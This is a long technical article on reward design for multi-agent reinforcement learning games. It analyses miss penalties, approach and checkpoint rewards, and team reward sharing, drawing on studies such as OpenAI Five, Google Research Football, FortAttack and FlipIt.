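Lample and Chaplot solved the problem by improving the agent's ability to detect enemies. During training, they had the network also predict whether an enemy was on the screen, using information from the game engine. Within a few hours its predictions were right 90% of the time, and the agent's performance improved greatly. They kept a penalty for shooting or losing ammunition in the final version but didn't publish its size.

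Bots for Unreal Tournament 2004, another shooting game, also learned with small penalties. In *Adaptive Shooting for Bots in First Person Shooter Games Using Reinforcement Learning*, Glavin and Madden (2014) rewarded a bot for the damage it did and deducted 1 point for each miss. In 60,000 lives against each of three levels of opponent, 21–27% of its shots hit. The paper's average rewards imply that a hit was worth about 9 to 11 points, so the bot needed to hit with only 8–10% of its shots to break even.

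*Learning to Shoot in First Person Shooter Games* (2018) gave 250 points for a hit and kept the penalty of 1, because these values worked best in a search over different rewards. The break-even hit rate was only 0.4%, and the bots started at about 20%. Their overall hit rates ranged from about 25% to 38%, and were higher for bots that kept the same aim for three steps at a time. Holding the aim made it easier to credit a hit to the shot that had caused it, and mattered much more than the paper's other technique, a larger reward for hits in a row.

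Neither Unreal Tournament bot could have stopped firing, though. Every action was a different way of aiming a shot, such as to the left of the opponent or at head height, so the penalty could only affect how the bot aimed. These bots show that an agent can learn to shoot despite small penalties, but not that it would keep firing under them if it were free to stop.

### How can designers discourage waste without stopping agents?

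The simplest remedy is a small penalty. For a given hit rate, the largest penalty at which firing still pays is *hR*/(1 − *h*). With a hit worth 3, this gives:

| Agent's hit rate | Largest penalty at which firing pays |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03 |
| 5% | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.33 |
| 25% | 1.00 |
| 40% | 2.00 |

A designer can let untrained agents play, count their hits and choose a penalty safely below the limit. The calculation should use the rewards the agent learns from, after any clipping. Multiplying all rewards by the same number does not change the break-even rate, but clipping can change it greatly, as it did in Space Fortress.

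A penalty small enough to keep an untrained agent shooting may be too small to stop a trained one from wasting shots. With a penalty of 0.1, any shot with more than a 3.2% chance of hitting is still worth taking. The designer could start with a small penalty and raise it as the agents' aim improves. *Enhancing Building Safety Design for Active Shooter Incidents* (2024), which trains a simulated attacker to search a building, does something similar with a penalty for walking into exterior walls. That penalty is smallest at the beginning because, according to the study, a large one could leave the agent standing still or circling at its starting point. The study doesn't report comparing this approach with a constant penalty.

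In self-play, a delayed penalty can still come too early. Suppose a guard hits 30% of the time against inexperienced attackers, and the designer raises the miss penalty to 1. If the attackers then learn to approach from the side and the guard's hit rate drops to 20%, firing loses reward on average. The guard may stop firing just when it needs to learn a new way to aim. It would be safer for the designer to keep monitoring the hit rate and lower the penalty if necessary.

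Another approach is to teach agents the firing pattern first, in an easier version of Space Fortress where the ship always faces the fortress. With the lower missile penalty, agents that learned the harder version from scratch scored 993 and destroyed 30 fortresses per game. Those that started from a network trained on the easier version scored 2403 and destroyed 40. Agarwal and colleagues didn't try this with the original penalty, so it isn't known whether a head start would have been enough to overcome it.

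Forcing an agent to take some random actions is less reliable. Lample and Chaplot kept at least 10% of actions random during training, which guarantees that an agent will sometimes fire. But most random shots are badly aimed, so the agent may just keep learning that firing loses points.

If an ammunition limit replaces the penalty, the agent loses no points for a miss. Suppose an untrained agent has three bullets, hits 5% of the time and gets 3 points for each hit. It earns 0.45 points on average by firing all three and nothing by holding fire, so it has no reason to stop firing. As it learns which shots are likely to hit, it can score more by saving its bullets for them. But the limit slows practice, because with three bullets this agent hits in only about one episode in seven. The agent also needs to know how many bullets it has left.

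When an action can't possibly work, such as firing an empty gun, the designer can just remove it. MiniHedgemony takes invalid actions off the list before the agent chooses. PyReason's simulator can block them after the agent chooses, so they have no effect, but the agent can still waste a turn trying. Neither method helps with a shot that might hit but probably won't.

Designers can also leave out the penalty and base the reward only on winning or losing. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent trained this way in an online strategy game. It reached superhuman play, even though its self-play games lasted about 730 turns on average. In a smaller test with four runs per reward, agents with potential-based shaping were 150 Elo ahead of those without it after a day of training and 90 ahead after two. But in earlier work on the same game,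 self-play without shaping reportedly led to an overly aggressive strategy that opponents could exploit, and the shaped agent beat the unshaped one in 71.9% of games.

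## What do rewards for approaching a target teach attackers and defenders?

A penalty for wasted actions can make an untrained agent passive. An approach reward encourages it to act, because it earns something for moving toward a target even if it has never reached one. In experiments, approach rewards often sped up learning, but some agents kept collecting them instead of winning.

### An agent that steps forward and back

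In the toy game, the attacker gets 0.5 for each square it advances and has no way to retreat. Suppose it can now also step back, and there is no guard and no time limit. Starting three squares away, it can walk straight in and win 10, or step forward and back forever:

| Discount factor | Walk straight in | Pace, with no penalty for retreating | Pace, losing 0.5 for each retreat |
|---|---|---|---|
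| 0.9 | 9.5 | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| 0.99 | 11.3 | 25.1 | 0.3 |

At a discount factor of 0.99, pacing is worth more than twice as much as winning. At 0.9, charging is better, but only because the base is undefended. If a guard stops nine charges in ten, charging loses reward on average, and pacing out of range is better at either discount factor. The attacker would look cautious, but it is only collecting its approach reward.

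Lecture slides on reward shaping from the University of Toronto give a similar example in which every step costs 1 point and each step toward the goal earns an extra 3. A step forward followed by a step back gains 1 point overall, so an agent can keep gaining points without reaching the goal. The slides also quote Randløv and Alstrøm's explanation that their bicycle agent rode in circles because it got no penalty for riding away from the goal.

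Players can collect reward by moving back and forth unless the penalty for retreating matches the reward for advancing. Garrido-Lestache Belinchon and Kedziora (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Collaboration with Attention-Based Actor-Critic Policies*, trained teams of three in a simple football game. Players gained reward for moving toward the ball and lost it for moving away. As printed, the formula multiplies the player's direction by the full distance to the ball, so a step counts for more when the ball is far away. Before scaling, a player 5 units from the ball loses 5 points by stepping back one unit, then gains 6 by stepping forward. The paper doesn't describe any players doing this. Its other rewards, such as one for moving the ball toward the opponent's goal, may have outweighed the small gain.

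### Checkpoints in football

Another way to prevent pacing is to reward each stage of an approach only once. Kurach, Raichuk and colleagues (2019) did this in *Google Research Football*, a football simulator whose native reward is +1 for scoring a goal and −1 for conceding one. They divided the opponent's half into ten regions by distance from the goal. A team gets 0.1 the first time it has the ball in each region, up to a total of 1 per episode. If it scores from further out, it also gets the checkpoint rewards it skipped, so a long shot that goes in earns as much as a goal from close range.

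They trained agents with and without checkpoint rewards, which makes this one of the clearest tests of an approach reward for attackers. The opponent was a scripted team. These are the average goal differences per game, over five training runs for each setting:

| Learning method and training steps | Easy opponent, goals only | Easy opponent, with checkpoints | Hard opponent, goals only | Hard opponent, with checkpoints |
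|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, 50 million | 0.09 | 8.71 | −1.39 | −0.75 |
| IMPALA, 20 million | −0.01 | −1.00 | −1.38 | −2.24 |
| IMPALA, 500 million | 5.14 | 12.83 | −0.47 | 3.15 |
| Ape-X DQN, 500 million | 8.16 | 7.06 | 0.27 | 1.20 |

PPO and IMPALA, two policy-gradient methods, eventually benefited greatly from checkpoints. At 20 million steps, however, IMPALA was doing worse with checkpoints than without them, so a short trial would have been misleading. Ape-X DQN, which estimates the value of each action, benefited much less. Checkpoints made little difference in short exercises that start close to the goal, where agents can find the native reward with little help.

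Some of the difference in results may come from the training settings rather than the checkpoint reward. Kurach and colleagues searched for the best settings separately for each reward, which is a fair way to find out how well each can work. For IMPALA, the best settings they found included a bonus for random behaviour that was about 170 times larger with checkpoints than without.

The scripted opponent also limits what the results show about self-play. In another of the paper's experiments, an agent trained against a frozen copy of a learned opponent beat it by about 12 goals a game, but narrowly lost on average to the scripted team. Defenders that learn might likewise find weaknesses in the attackers that scripted defenders never exploit.

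Checkpoints can distort play more in short episodes than in long ones. In a full match, a team can collect at most 1 point from checkpoints but can score many goals, so the native reward soon outweighs the checkpoint reward. In an exercise that ends with the first goal or lost ball, a player that carries the ball through all ten regions and then loses it still gets 1 point, half of the 2 points it would get by scoring. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses checkpoints in a short exercise of this kind, also with a maximum of 2 points.

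### A zero-sum version

When both sides learn, a designer can penalise the defenders for each checkpoint region the attackers reach. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2023) does this in three football exercises. The attackers get +0.1 and the defenders −0.1 for each new region, in addition to +1 and −1 for a goal, so the two sides' rewards always sum to zero and their interests remain completely opposed.

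The sides are still playing a different game from one in which only goals count. Suppose a defender can either challenge the attackers early or drop back toward its goal. Its expected losses might be:

| Defender's plan | Chance of conceding | Regions lost if no goal | Expected loss, goals only | Expected loss with checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge early | 30% | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Drop back | 20% | 5 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

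With checkpoint rewards, the defender loses 2 points when it concedes a goal, because the attackers also receive any checkpoint rewards they skipped. Dropping back concedes fewer goals, but the defender loses another 0.5 points in the 80% of episodes without a goal. It therefore scores better by challenging early, even though it concedes more often.

Chen and colleagues didn't test whether checkpoints had this effect, since all their agents had the same reward, checkpoints included. They compared training methods and found that their method for choosing starting positions produced policies that were harder to exploit.

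### Defenders that chase attackers

For a defender, the nearest equivalent is a reward for closing in on an attacker. Kliem and Dasgupta (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Improved Learning in Real-time Strategy Game Play*, tested this in a capture-the-flag game for two simulated boats. The attacker tries to take a flag from the defender's base and carry it home. The defender tries to get within 10 metres of the attacker and tag it. Each side has its own points:

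| Event | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| Defender tags attacker before it takes the flag, or attacker leaves the field | −1 | +2 |
| Defender tags attacker after it takes the flag | −2 | +1 |
| Attacker takes the flag | +1 | −1 |
| Attacker brings the flag home | +2 | −2 |
| Attacker tags defender, or defender leaves the field | +2 | −2 |

Kliem and Dasgupta trained only the defender, using two scripted attackers: an easy one that followed a fixed route and a hard one that dodged. They compared the game's points alone with the same points plus a reward for being near the attacker, a penalty for being near the edge of the field, or both. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of the reward for being near the attacker, at least for a defender facing scripted attackers.

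Against the easy attacker, the edge penalty shortened training more than the reward for closing in, because it kept the defender near the middle of the field, where the attacker always passed. Against the hard attacker, staying in the middle left too much open water, and the reward for closing in shortened training more. But in the first version of the experiment, the added rewards lowered final scores against the hard attacker by about 20%. Making these rewards change twice as steeply with distance avoided this loss, and scores levelled off after about 400,000 steps instead of 550,000.

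Against the hard attacker, combining the edge penalty with the chasing reward gave worse scores than using either one alone. Kliem and Dasgupta looked at the defender's movements and found that the chasing reward often drew it off the field, and it lost 2 points each time. Giving the edge penalty about twice the weight of the chasing reward could fix the problem.

They also tried rewarding the defender for saving energy, which had almost the opposite effect. Against the hard attacker, the defender learned to wait beside its flag and tag the attacker on its way out. Its score was 50–60% lower than with the other added rewards, partly because letting the attacker take the flag and then tagging it earns the defender −1 + 1 = 0 points, while an early tag earns 2. Chasing was worth the risk in this game, but it might not be if briefly losing the flag carried no penalty.

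The exact form of the chasing reward is unclear. Kliem and Dasgupta describe their shaping as potential-based, which would reward changes in distance, but the printed formula depends on the current distance. If the defender received that amount at every step, it could keep collecting reward by following an attacker without tagging it. A learning opponent could exploit this with a decoy. Suppose the defender gets 0.1 per step for staying close to any attacker and 10 for preventing a breach. Following a decoy for 100 steps while another attacker entered the base would give it as much reward as preventing the breach.

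### Assigned attackers in perimeter defence

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Mean Field Reinforcement Learning for Perimeter-defense Game*, used a reward for changes in distance. Their simulated aircraft defend a dome-shaped area against an equal number of attackers, and a matching algorithm assigns one attacker to each defender. At every step, a defender's reward includes:

- 10 times the reduction in its distance from the assigned attacker, which becomes a penalty if the distance grows
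- 10 for intercepting the attacker
- −0.01 for the time used
- −0.03 for each teammate within the safety distance.

Ignoring discounting, flying back and forth earns nothing here, but the distance term is large compared with the others. Closing one unit of distance earns as much as an interception, and closing 0.003 units offsets the penalty for one step spent too close to a teammate. A defender that starts 1.5 units from its attacker and ends 0.3 units away without intercepting it gets 12 points from the distance term.

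The defender also gets this reward when its attacker closes the distance, so it can gain points by hovering near the dome as the attacker flies in, without trying to intercept. The reward may also favour the wrong route. Wang and colleagues calculated that, in a simplified contest between one attacker and one defender, the defender should fly straight to the point where the attacker will cross the perimeter. But flying directly at the attacker may reduce the distance sooner, and discounting makes early rewards worth more.

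Their main experiments compare learning methods that all use this reward, so they don't isolate the effect of the distance term. The experiments use 10 to 50 agents, with five training runs per setting. Only the defenders learn. The attackers head for their best crossing points at full speed and can't learn to lure their assigned defenders away, so the experiments don't test how well the reward would work against the kind of deception that emerged in FortAttack.

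### Fading out the reward during training

A designer can also use an approach reward early in training and then remove it. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, did this with simulated bodies that had to learn to walk before they could compete. At each step, an agent's reward was:

α × exploration reward + (1 − α) × competition reward

Agents receive the competition reward, usually 1,000 for a win and −1,000 for a loss, only at the end of an episode. The exploration reward has weight α and the competition reward has weight 1 − α. The weight α falls linearly from 1 to 0 over the first 500 rounds of training, or 1,000 rounds in a penalty-kick game. Halfway through this decline, an exploration reward of 4 counts as 2 and a win counts as 500. Agents typically received the exploration reward for only the first 10–15% of training, and the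 competition reward alone after that.

The exploration reward combined terms for movement, staying upright and distance. Attackers and defenders had different distance terms:

| Game | Agent | Distance term at each step |
|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | Runner | Minus its distance from the goal |
| You Shall Not Pass | Blocker | Plus the runner's distance from the goal |
| Kick and Defend | Kicker | Minus its distance from the ball and the ball's distance from the goal |
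| Kick and Defend | Defender | Plus the ball's distance from the goal |
| Sumo | Both wrestlers | Minus the distance from the centre of the ring |

The blocker and the defender get more reward when the threat is farther from the goal, not when they are closer to the threat, so they have less reason to follow a decoy than they would under a chasing reward. The sumo term does not depend on the opponent. OpenAI's *Competitive self play* explains that the researchers took an existing reward for teaching a humanoid to walk, removed the speed term and added the distance from the centre.

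To test fading, Bansal and colleagues also trained agents that received both rewards in full throughout, and played them against agents trained with fading. The two kinds of agent met in sumo and the penalty-kick game, with 800 games at each of several points in training. The agents trained with fading won by a clear margin and needed less training. Without fading, sumo wrestlers learned only to stand and move toward the centre. The penalty-kick defender learned to stay upright but not to defend, and the kicker carried the ball to the goal instead of kicking it, a tactic that a defender trained with fading could easily stop.

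The rewards help to explain these habits. A humanoid got 5 points for each step it stayed upright, so standing for 200 steps earned as much as a win, ignoring discounting. If the ball is directly between the kicker and the goal, the kicker's distance to the ball plus the ball's distance to the goal equals the kicker's distance to the goal. Walking forward with the ball reduces that sum, but kicking it forward doesn't change the sum until the ball passes the goal line.

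This is good evidence that a permanent exploration reward can produce agents that lose to better ones, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the approach term, because all the exploration terms faded together. The agents without fading also received the full competition reward from the start, while the others received it gradually. A cleaner test would fade only the distance term and keep everything else the same.

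Once α reaches zero, the agents are playing the original game, so the exploration reward can no longer make a bad strategy worthwhile. It can still affect which strategies they have learned by then. The designer also has to choose when to remove it, because if it disappears before an agent can walk, the agent may never win often enough to learn from the competition reward.

### What later designers have done

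In later work, Peterson, Allred and colleagues (2025, *HARL-A*) trained four-legged and wheeled robots for simulated sumo in stages, removing approach rewards before the last one. The four-legged robots first learned to walk to a target. Each robot then practised pushing a block out of the ring, with rewards for approaching the block and moving it toward the edge. In the final stage, teams competed with a reward based only on who left the ring and whether time ran out. The wheeled robots learned to target their opponents' legs, and the four-legged ones learned to drag opponents out. The study doesn't compare this staged training with gradual fading or with permanent approach rewards.

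Designers can also let training adjust the approach rewards. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* describes simulated football players whose shaping rewards were tuned automatically as a population of agents competed. The players first moved at random, then chased the ball, and later showed signs of cooperation, which the shaping rewards didn't encourage.

Garrido-Lestache Belinchon and Kedziora kept their reward for moving toward the ball and added one for staying away from teammates. With one of their three learning methods, every player still chased the ball. That method never reached the training stages with a learning opponent, so this behaviour may reflect unfinished training as much as the approach reward. Another method produced a goalkeeper and a group of attackers who crowded around the ball, and the third produced a steadier formation.

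## How do team win bonuses change individual behaviour?

A team bonus goes to every member for a shared result, while an approach reward goes only to the agent that moved. The team bonus can lead an agent to do something that helps only its teammates, such as drawing fire, but it can also reward an agent that did nothing.

### The credit problem

Suppose three guards each get 10 when their team wins and −10 when it loses. In one game, two of them shoot all the attackers while the third stands in a corner. All three get 10, so the training update makes everything they did more likely, including standing in the corner. The credit problem is that an agent can learn from the bonus that its team won, but not what its own actions contributed.

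In principle, a guard can learn the value of helping by averaging over many games. If the team wins 60% of games when the third guard helps and 50% when it doesn't, helping adds 2 points on average. But the result of a single game swings by 20 points, so the guard would need roughly 200 games with its help and 200 without to distinguish the difference clearly from chance. Its teammates would also have to play the same way throughout. A personal reward for a kill arrives immediately and doesn't depend on how the teammates did.

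The problem grows with the size of the team. Suppose each of five guards receives the team's average reward, and their individual rewards vary equally and independently. A guard's good move then raises the reward it receives by only a fifth as much, and that reward also varies with the luck of its four teammates. The guard therefore needs five times as many games to detect the effect of its move as it would with individual rewards.

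### Mixing individual and team rewards

Designers can also choose something in between. In OpenAI Five, Berner and colleagues calculated each agent's final reward as:

r_i′ = (1 − τ) · r_i + τ · (team mean)

Here r_i is agent *i*'s own reward, and τ, called "team spirit", runs from 0 to 1. At 0 each agent keeps its own reward, and at 1 every teammate gets the team average.

Suppose one of three guards can sacrifice itself so that the team wins. It gets −6 for dying and the two survivors get 6 each, so the team average is 2. If it holds back, the game is a draw and all three get 0.

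| τ | Guard that dies | Each survivor | Better choice for the first guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 6 | Hold back |
| 0.5 | −2 | 4 | Hold back |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | Sacrifice itself |

The three rewards add up to 6 in every row, because the formula only moves reward between teammates. The sacrifice benefits the team at any τ, but the guard making it benefits only if τ is above 0.75.

Mixing also affects free-riding, in which an agent leaves the work to others and still collects the bonus. Suppose a win brings 10 to each of five guards, and one guard can raise the chance of winning by 5 percentage points by firing, at a loss of 1 in miss penalties. Without mixing, firing changes the guard's reward by 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so it does better to hold fire, although the team would gain 2.5 − 1 = 1.5. With τ = 1, the guard bears only a fifth of the penalty, so firing earns it 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3.

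Full sharing therefore removes the reason to free-ride, but an agent may still do nothing because the reward is too noisy for it to tell that its help matters. Both problems look the same to someone watching the game, but more sharing can fix free-riding while making the noise problem worse.

### Team spirit in OpenAI Five

OpenAI's solution was to increase reward sharing during training, raising τ from 0.3 to 1.0 in OpenAI Five. *Dota Reward Function* (dfarhi, 2018), an earlier description of the rewards, gives a rise from 0.2 to 0.97. It explains that agents learn the effects of their own actions more easily when rewarded individually, but should later take their teammates into account.

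Berner and colleagues tested different values of τ in smaller training runs. Agents with τ = 0 improved fastest at first, but those with 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook them, and 0.5 was best at medium skill levels. The researchers expected 1.0 to be best late in training, because the team's success was the real goal, but these runs ended well before that stage. In a second full-scale run, the agents matched OpenAI Five's skill before τ had risen above 0.8, so complete sharing wasn't necessary to reach that level.

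Raising τ also changes how much agents risk for a win. The reward table lists −1 for a hero that dies and 5 for every hero on the winning team. At τ = 0, a hero that dies loses the full point, so a win counts 5 times as much as its death. At τ = 1, the hero and its four teammates each lose 0.2 but still receive 5 for a win, so a win counts 25 times as much to the hero that dies. A designer can therefore make death matter less relative to winning without changing the table.

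The 2018 notes also explain that the zero-sum correction, which subtracts the enemy team's average reward, prevents both teams from gaining at once. For example, heroes get 0.006 points for each unit of gold. If all ten heroes collected 1,000 gold early in the game, each would gain about 6 points without a fight, but the subtraction cancels that gain.

The correction also rewards defence automatically. A team gets no direct reward for saving a tower, but it avoids the loss it would suffer if the enemies earned points for destroying it.

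### Who receives the bonus in FortAttack?

In FortAttack, Deka and Sycara applied the guards' win bonus and the penalty for losing the fort only to guards that were still alive. Nobody has compared this rule with others, so its effects can only be inferred.

Suppose a guard gets 10 for a win, −10 for a loss and −3 for being shot. Leaving aside games that run out of time, its expected rewards in two situations are:

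| Situation | Guard's choice | Chance of winning | Only living guards share the result | All guards share the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guards ahead | Stay safe | 60% | 2 | 2 |
| Guards ahead | Draw fire and die | 80% | −3 | 3 |
| Guards behind | Stay alive | 20% | −6 | −6 |
| Guards behind | Die for nothing | 10% | −3 | −11 |

The living-only rule encourages guards to protect themselves when they are ahead, even if a sacrifice would make a win more likely. When they are behind, it encourages them to die early, because a dead guard avoids the penalty for losing. With these numbers, a guard is better off being shot whenever the chance of winning is below 35%. Including dead guards in both the bonus and the penalty would fix both problems.

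The rule also allows free-riding. A guard that hides at the back gets the full bonus if its teammates kill every attacker, and it avoids any penalty for missed shots. The separate reward for kills discourages this, since a guard that never fires can't earn it.

Attackers can't free-ride in this way, because only the one that reaches the fort gets the high reward. But a decoy gets nothing for distracting the guards, so in the strategy that Deka and Sycara called deception, the attackers on the right may have been trying to get in themselves, encouraged by their approach rewards, while the one on the left took advantage of the distraction. The penalty for losing the whole team falls on the attackers killed last, so an attacker that is sure to lose does better to die earlier.

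### Possession rewards in a sports game

Zhao, Borovikov and colleagues at the video game company Electronic Arts compared team and individual rewards directly in *On Multi-Agent Learning in Team Sports Games* (2019). They used a simplified team sport, apparently ice hockey. Agents got 1 for scoring a goal and −1 for conceding one. In a one-on-one game, an agent with only these rewards scored 22% of the goals against a scripted opponent and didn't learn to defend. Adding rewards of 0.8 for gaining possession and −0.8 for losing it raised its share to 80%.

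The next question was who should get the possession reward in a two-against-two game. Only one agent learned, while scripts controlled its teammate and both opponents.

| Possession reward for the learning agent | Its share of goals | Teammate's share | Opponents' share | What it learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.8 when anyone on its team gains or loses possession | Not given | Not given | Not given | No useful attack or defence, and its team lost overall |
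| ±0.8 when it gains or loses possession itself | 54% | 20% | 26% | To chase opponents, take possession and shoot |
| The same, and −0.8 when its teammate loses possession | 20% | 46% | 34% | To guard its own goal and pass to its teammate |

The credit problem is a likely reason for the first result, since the agent was rewarded and penalised for things its teammate did. The third result, that the agent passed more, is harder to predict from the reward, since the extra penalty might have made it keep the puck away from its teammate.

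Agents also took on different roles under the same reward. Zhao and colleagues used the attacking agent as a fixed teammate and trained a second agent with the same individual rewards. The second agent became a defender that won back possession and passed to the attacker. Together they scored 76% of the goals. The second agent presumably gained more by defending because its teammate already attacked well.

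Individual rewards also had problems. In the one-on-one game, an agent trained with PPO took possession and then wandered around its own half until time ran out. The scripted opponent never chased it there, so the agent kept its 0.8 points without risk.

When a single policy controlled both players and learned with team rewards, it also failed to learn anything useful. But controlling two players is harder than controlling one, so the team rewards may not have caused the failure. Zhao and colleagues describe the project as work in progress and report no repeated runs. They didn't try partial reward sharing, which helped in OpenAI Five.

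Team rewards were more successful in Grupen's (2023) dissertation, *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, which found that agents chasing a target needed a shared reward to learn sophisticated coordination. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Zhao's result, because Zhao's agent could take possession and score alone, while Grupen's pursuers had to cooperate more closely the slower they were. Sharing rewards probably matters most when no agent can succeed by itself. Even with a shared reward, the pursuers tended to learn strategies in which one of them made most of the captures.

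### Sharing between unequal teammates

Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested sharing between two types of simulated aircraft. One was more agile and carried rockets, while the other was slower and had no rockets but had a longer-range cannon. Each team had one of each type and fought scripted opponents.

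Under the individual scheme, an aircraft gained 1 to 2 points for a kill, lost 2 for being shot down or for shooting down its teammate, and lost 5 for leaving the area. The shared scheme added half the teammate's reward to the aircraft's own. In a team of two, this gives the same balance between own and team reward as τ = 2/3, with all rewards 1.5 times as large. OpenAI Five started training with much less sharing.

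In 1,000 test fights per scheme, agents trained with individual rewards did best and those trained with shared rewards did worst. A third scheme, which also penalised the victim when one teammate shot down another, ranked between them. It reduced friendly fire but led to more draws, which Selmonaj and colleagues interpret as a sign of greater caution.

Under the individual scheme, the agile and slower types both averaged a reward of about 1 in training. With sharing, the agile type's reward rose and the slower type's fell. Selmonaj and colleagues suspected that the slower type had become "lazy agents", leaving the fighting to its teammate.

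The rise in the agile type's reward doesn't by itself show that it fought better, because sharing also changed what the reward measured. If each type had still earned 1 point itself, each would now have received 1.5. The fall in the slower type's reward is more informative, because it happened even though that reward now included half of its teammate's. Sharing also halves the difference between the two types' rewards. If the agile type earned 1.6 and the slower type −0.2, they would receive 1.5 and 0.6, a difference of 0.9 instead of 1.8.

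Free-riding is one possible explanation. Another is that the slower type may have fought as often but learned less, because its teammate's results made its own reward noisier. Counts of shots and kills for each type would help distinguish these explanations. The paper gives kill counts for each type under the individual and friendly-fire schemes, but not under the shared one.

### Seven rewards for knights and archers

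*Emergent Coalitions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ševčík, 2026), a bachelor's thesis from Brno University of Technology, compared more reward schemes and repeated each training run. It used a modified version of Knights, Archers and Zombies, a game in which two knights and two archers hold off scripted zombies, some with shields that only knights can break. An episode ends when all four agents die, a zombie gets past them, or 900 steps have passed.

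Ševčík trained agents under seven schemes, with five runs each and the same learning settings. The last column gives the average length of an episode and the standard deviation between runs:

| Scheme | Change to the reward for kills | Steps survived |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | Small reward for each step alive, larger when more teammates are alive; −2 for every survivor when a teammate dies | 701 ± 6 |
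| Shared Reward | Killer keeps half; agents that attacked in the same step split the rest | 609 ± 64 |
| Coalition | Killer keeps everything; living teammates nearby split an extra 70% | 583 ± 23 |
| Baseline | None | 556 ± 28 |
| Egalitarian | Penalty for unequal experience points; bonus when the agent with the fewest makes a kill | 553 ± 32 |
| Zero-Sum | Killer gets 20% extra, which its teammates pay for | 534 ± 81 |
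| Territorial | Bonus for kills in the agent's own half of the map; penalty for leaving it | 432 ± 63 |

The Survival scheme clearly beat the baseline. But it rewarded agents for staying alive, which is also what the last column measures, so its success isn't good evidence that team rewards help in general. The two schemes that shared rewards for kills did slightly better than the baseline on average, but with five runs each, the differences could easily be due to chance.

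The schemes had clearer effects on how the agents played. Under Survival, knights fought in front while archers stayed behind them. Under Coalition, which rewarded only nearby teammates, the agents formed a tight group. Under Shared Reward, the agents spread out, and the archers attacked in 67% of the steps in which they were alive, compared with 27% under Survival and 21% under Coalition.

The Shared Reward scheme probably encouraged this constant firing. If one agent makes a kill worth 1 point while another fires at nothing, the first gets 0.75 and the second gets 0.25. An agent that doesn't fire gets nothing. The scheme therefore rewards some wasted shots, which is the opposite of a wasted-action penalty.

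Ševčík also removed one agent at a time from the trained teams. Without one of its archers, the Shared Reward team survived only 2 fewer steps on average, so the archers' frequent shots seem to have added little. This could be free-riding, or archers may simply have been less useful in this game. The Zero-Sum team survived only 4 fewer steps without an archer, even though its scheme penalised agents for their teammates' kills. Removing a knight shortened episodes by 122 to 451 steps, depending on the scheme.

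The ranking also depended on the game's rules. When Ševčík let archers break shields too, Shared Reward came first with 668 steps, and Survival fell to 573, close to the baseline. None of these experiments included opponents that learn, which might have found ways to exploit a tight group or a team that fires constantly.

### How a team bonus weakens a miss penalty

A guard that gets a team bonus has a reason to accept some missed shots, because its hits help the team win. Suppose a miss costs *c*, a kill brings no reward of its own, and each guard gets *B* more for a win than for a loss. If a hit raises the chance of winning by *q*, the break-even hit rate is *c*/(*qB* + *c*). With a miss penalty of 1, this gives:

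| Team bonus | Break-even rate if a hit adds 10 percentage points to the chance of winning | Break-even rate if a hit adds 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 91% |
| 50 | 17% | 67% |
| 100 | 9% | 50% |

A larger team win bonus makes a guard more willing to shoot despite the same penalty for missing. The bonus has much less effect when a hit hardly changes the team's chance of winning, for example because teammates would probably win anyway. If hits made no difference to the result, a bonus of any size would not encourage the guard to shoot.

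Reward mixing can have the same effect as a larger bonus. When five guards share rewards fully (τ = 1), a shooter that misses receives only 0.2 of a 1-point penalty, but its team bonus stays the same. If the bonus is 10 and a hit raises the chance of winning by 10 percentage points, the break-even hit rate falls from 50% to 17%, the same as with a bonus of 50 and no mixing. A designer who increases τ during training may therefore have to raise the miss penalty to discourage wasted shots as strongly as before.

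All this assumes agents can connect their shots with a win that may come much later. Discounting weakens that connection because it shrinks the later win bonus but not the immediate miss penalty. If the game ends 100 steps after the shot and the discount factor is 0.99, a bonus of 50 is worth about 18 when the guard fires, and the break-even rate rises from 17% to 35%. With a factor of 0.95, the bonus is worth only 0.3 and the break-even rate is 97%.

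Noise also makes the connection between hits and wins harder to learn, and a larger bonus doesn't help. Raising the bonus from 10 to 50 makes the average benefit of a hit five times larger, but it also makes the random swings between wins and losses five times larger. Early in training, an agent might learn that misses lose points long before it learns that hits win games. Agents in Space Fortress stopped firing when hits brought no reward of their own, and untrained guards might do the same despite a large team bonus. A small personal reward for each hit would be safer.

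In FortAttack, the same miss penalty might deter attackers more than guards. A guard that helps to kill every attacker gets the bonus if it survives, but an attacker that shoots a guard gets the high reward only if it then reaches the fort. If the reward is 50, the miss penalty is 1 and a hit raises the team's chance of winning by 10 percentage points, a guard that is sure to survive breaks even when 17% of its shots hit. If the attacker that fired reaches the fort in only one of every five wins, its expected bonus per win is 10, and it breaks even when 50% of its shots hit. Both sides also get a reward for each kill, which would narrow the gap.

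Equal penalties in FortAttack might therefore not affect attackers and guards equally, and the attackers' larger penalty may have widened an existing difference between them. Attackers may already have had less reason to shoot than guards did, which makes it somewhat less likely that they won under the other penalties by shooting more freely.

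## What do computer-security games show about unequal action costs?

FortAttack does not show how the balance shifts as one side's penalty grows, but a simpler game from computer security has an exact answer. In *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013), an attacker and a defender compete for one resource, such as a password or a server, and each incurs its own penalty for every move.

### The rules of FlipIt

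Either player can move at any moment, and a move always gives that player the resource. The attacker's move might represent learning a password, and the defender's might represent changing it. Neither player sees the other's moves, so a player has to move to find out who held the resource.

A player's benefit is the fraction of time it holds the resource, minus the cost of its moves per unit of time. If each move costs as much as one second of possession is worth, a defender that moves every four seconds and holds the resource 70% of the time has a benefit of 0.70 − 0.25 = 0.45.

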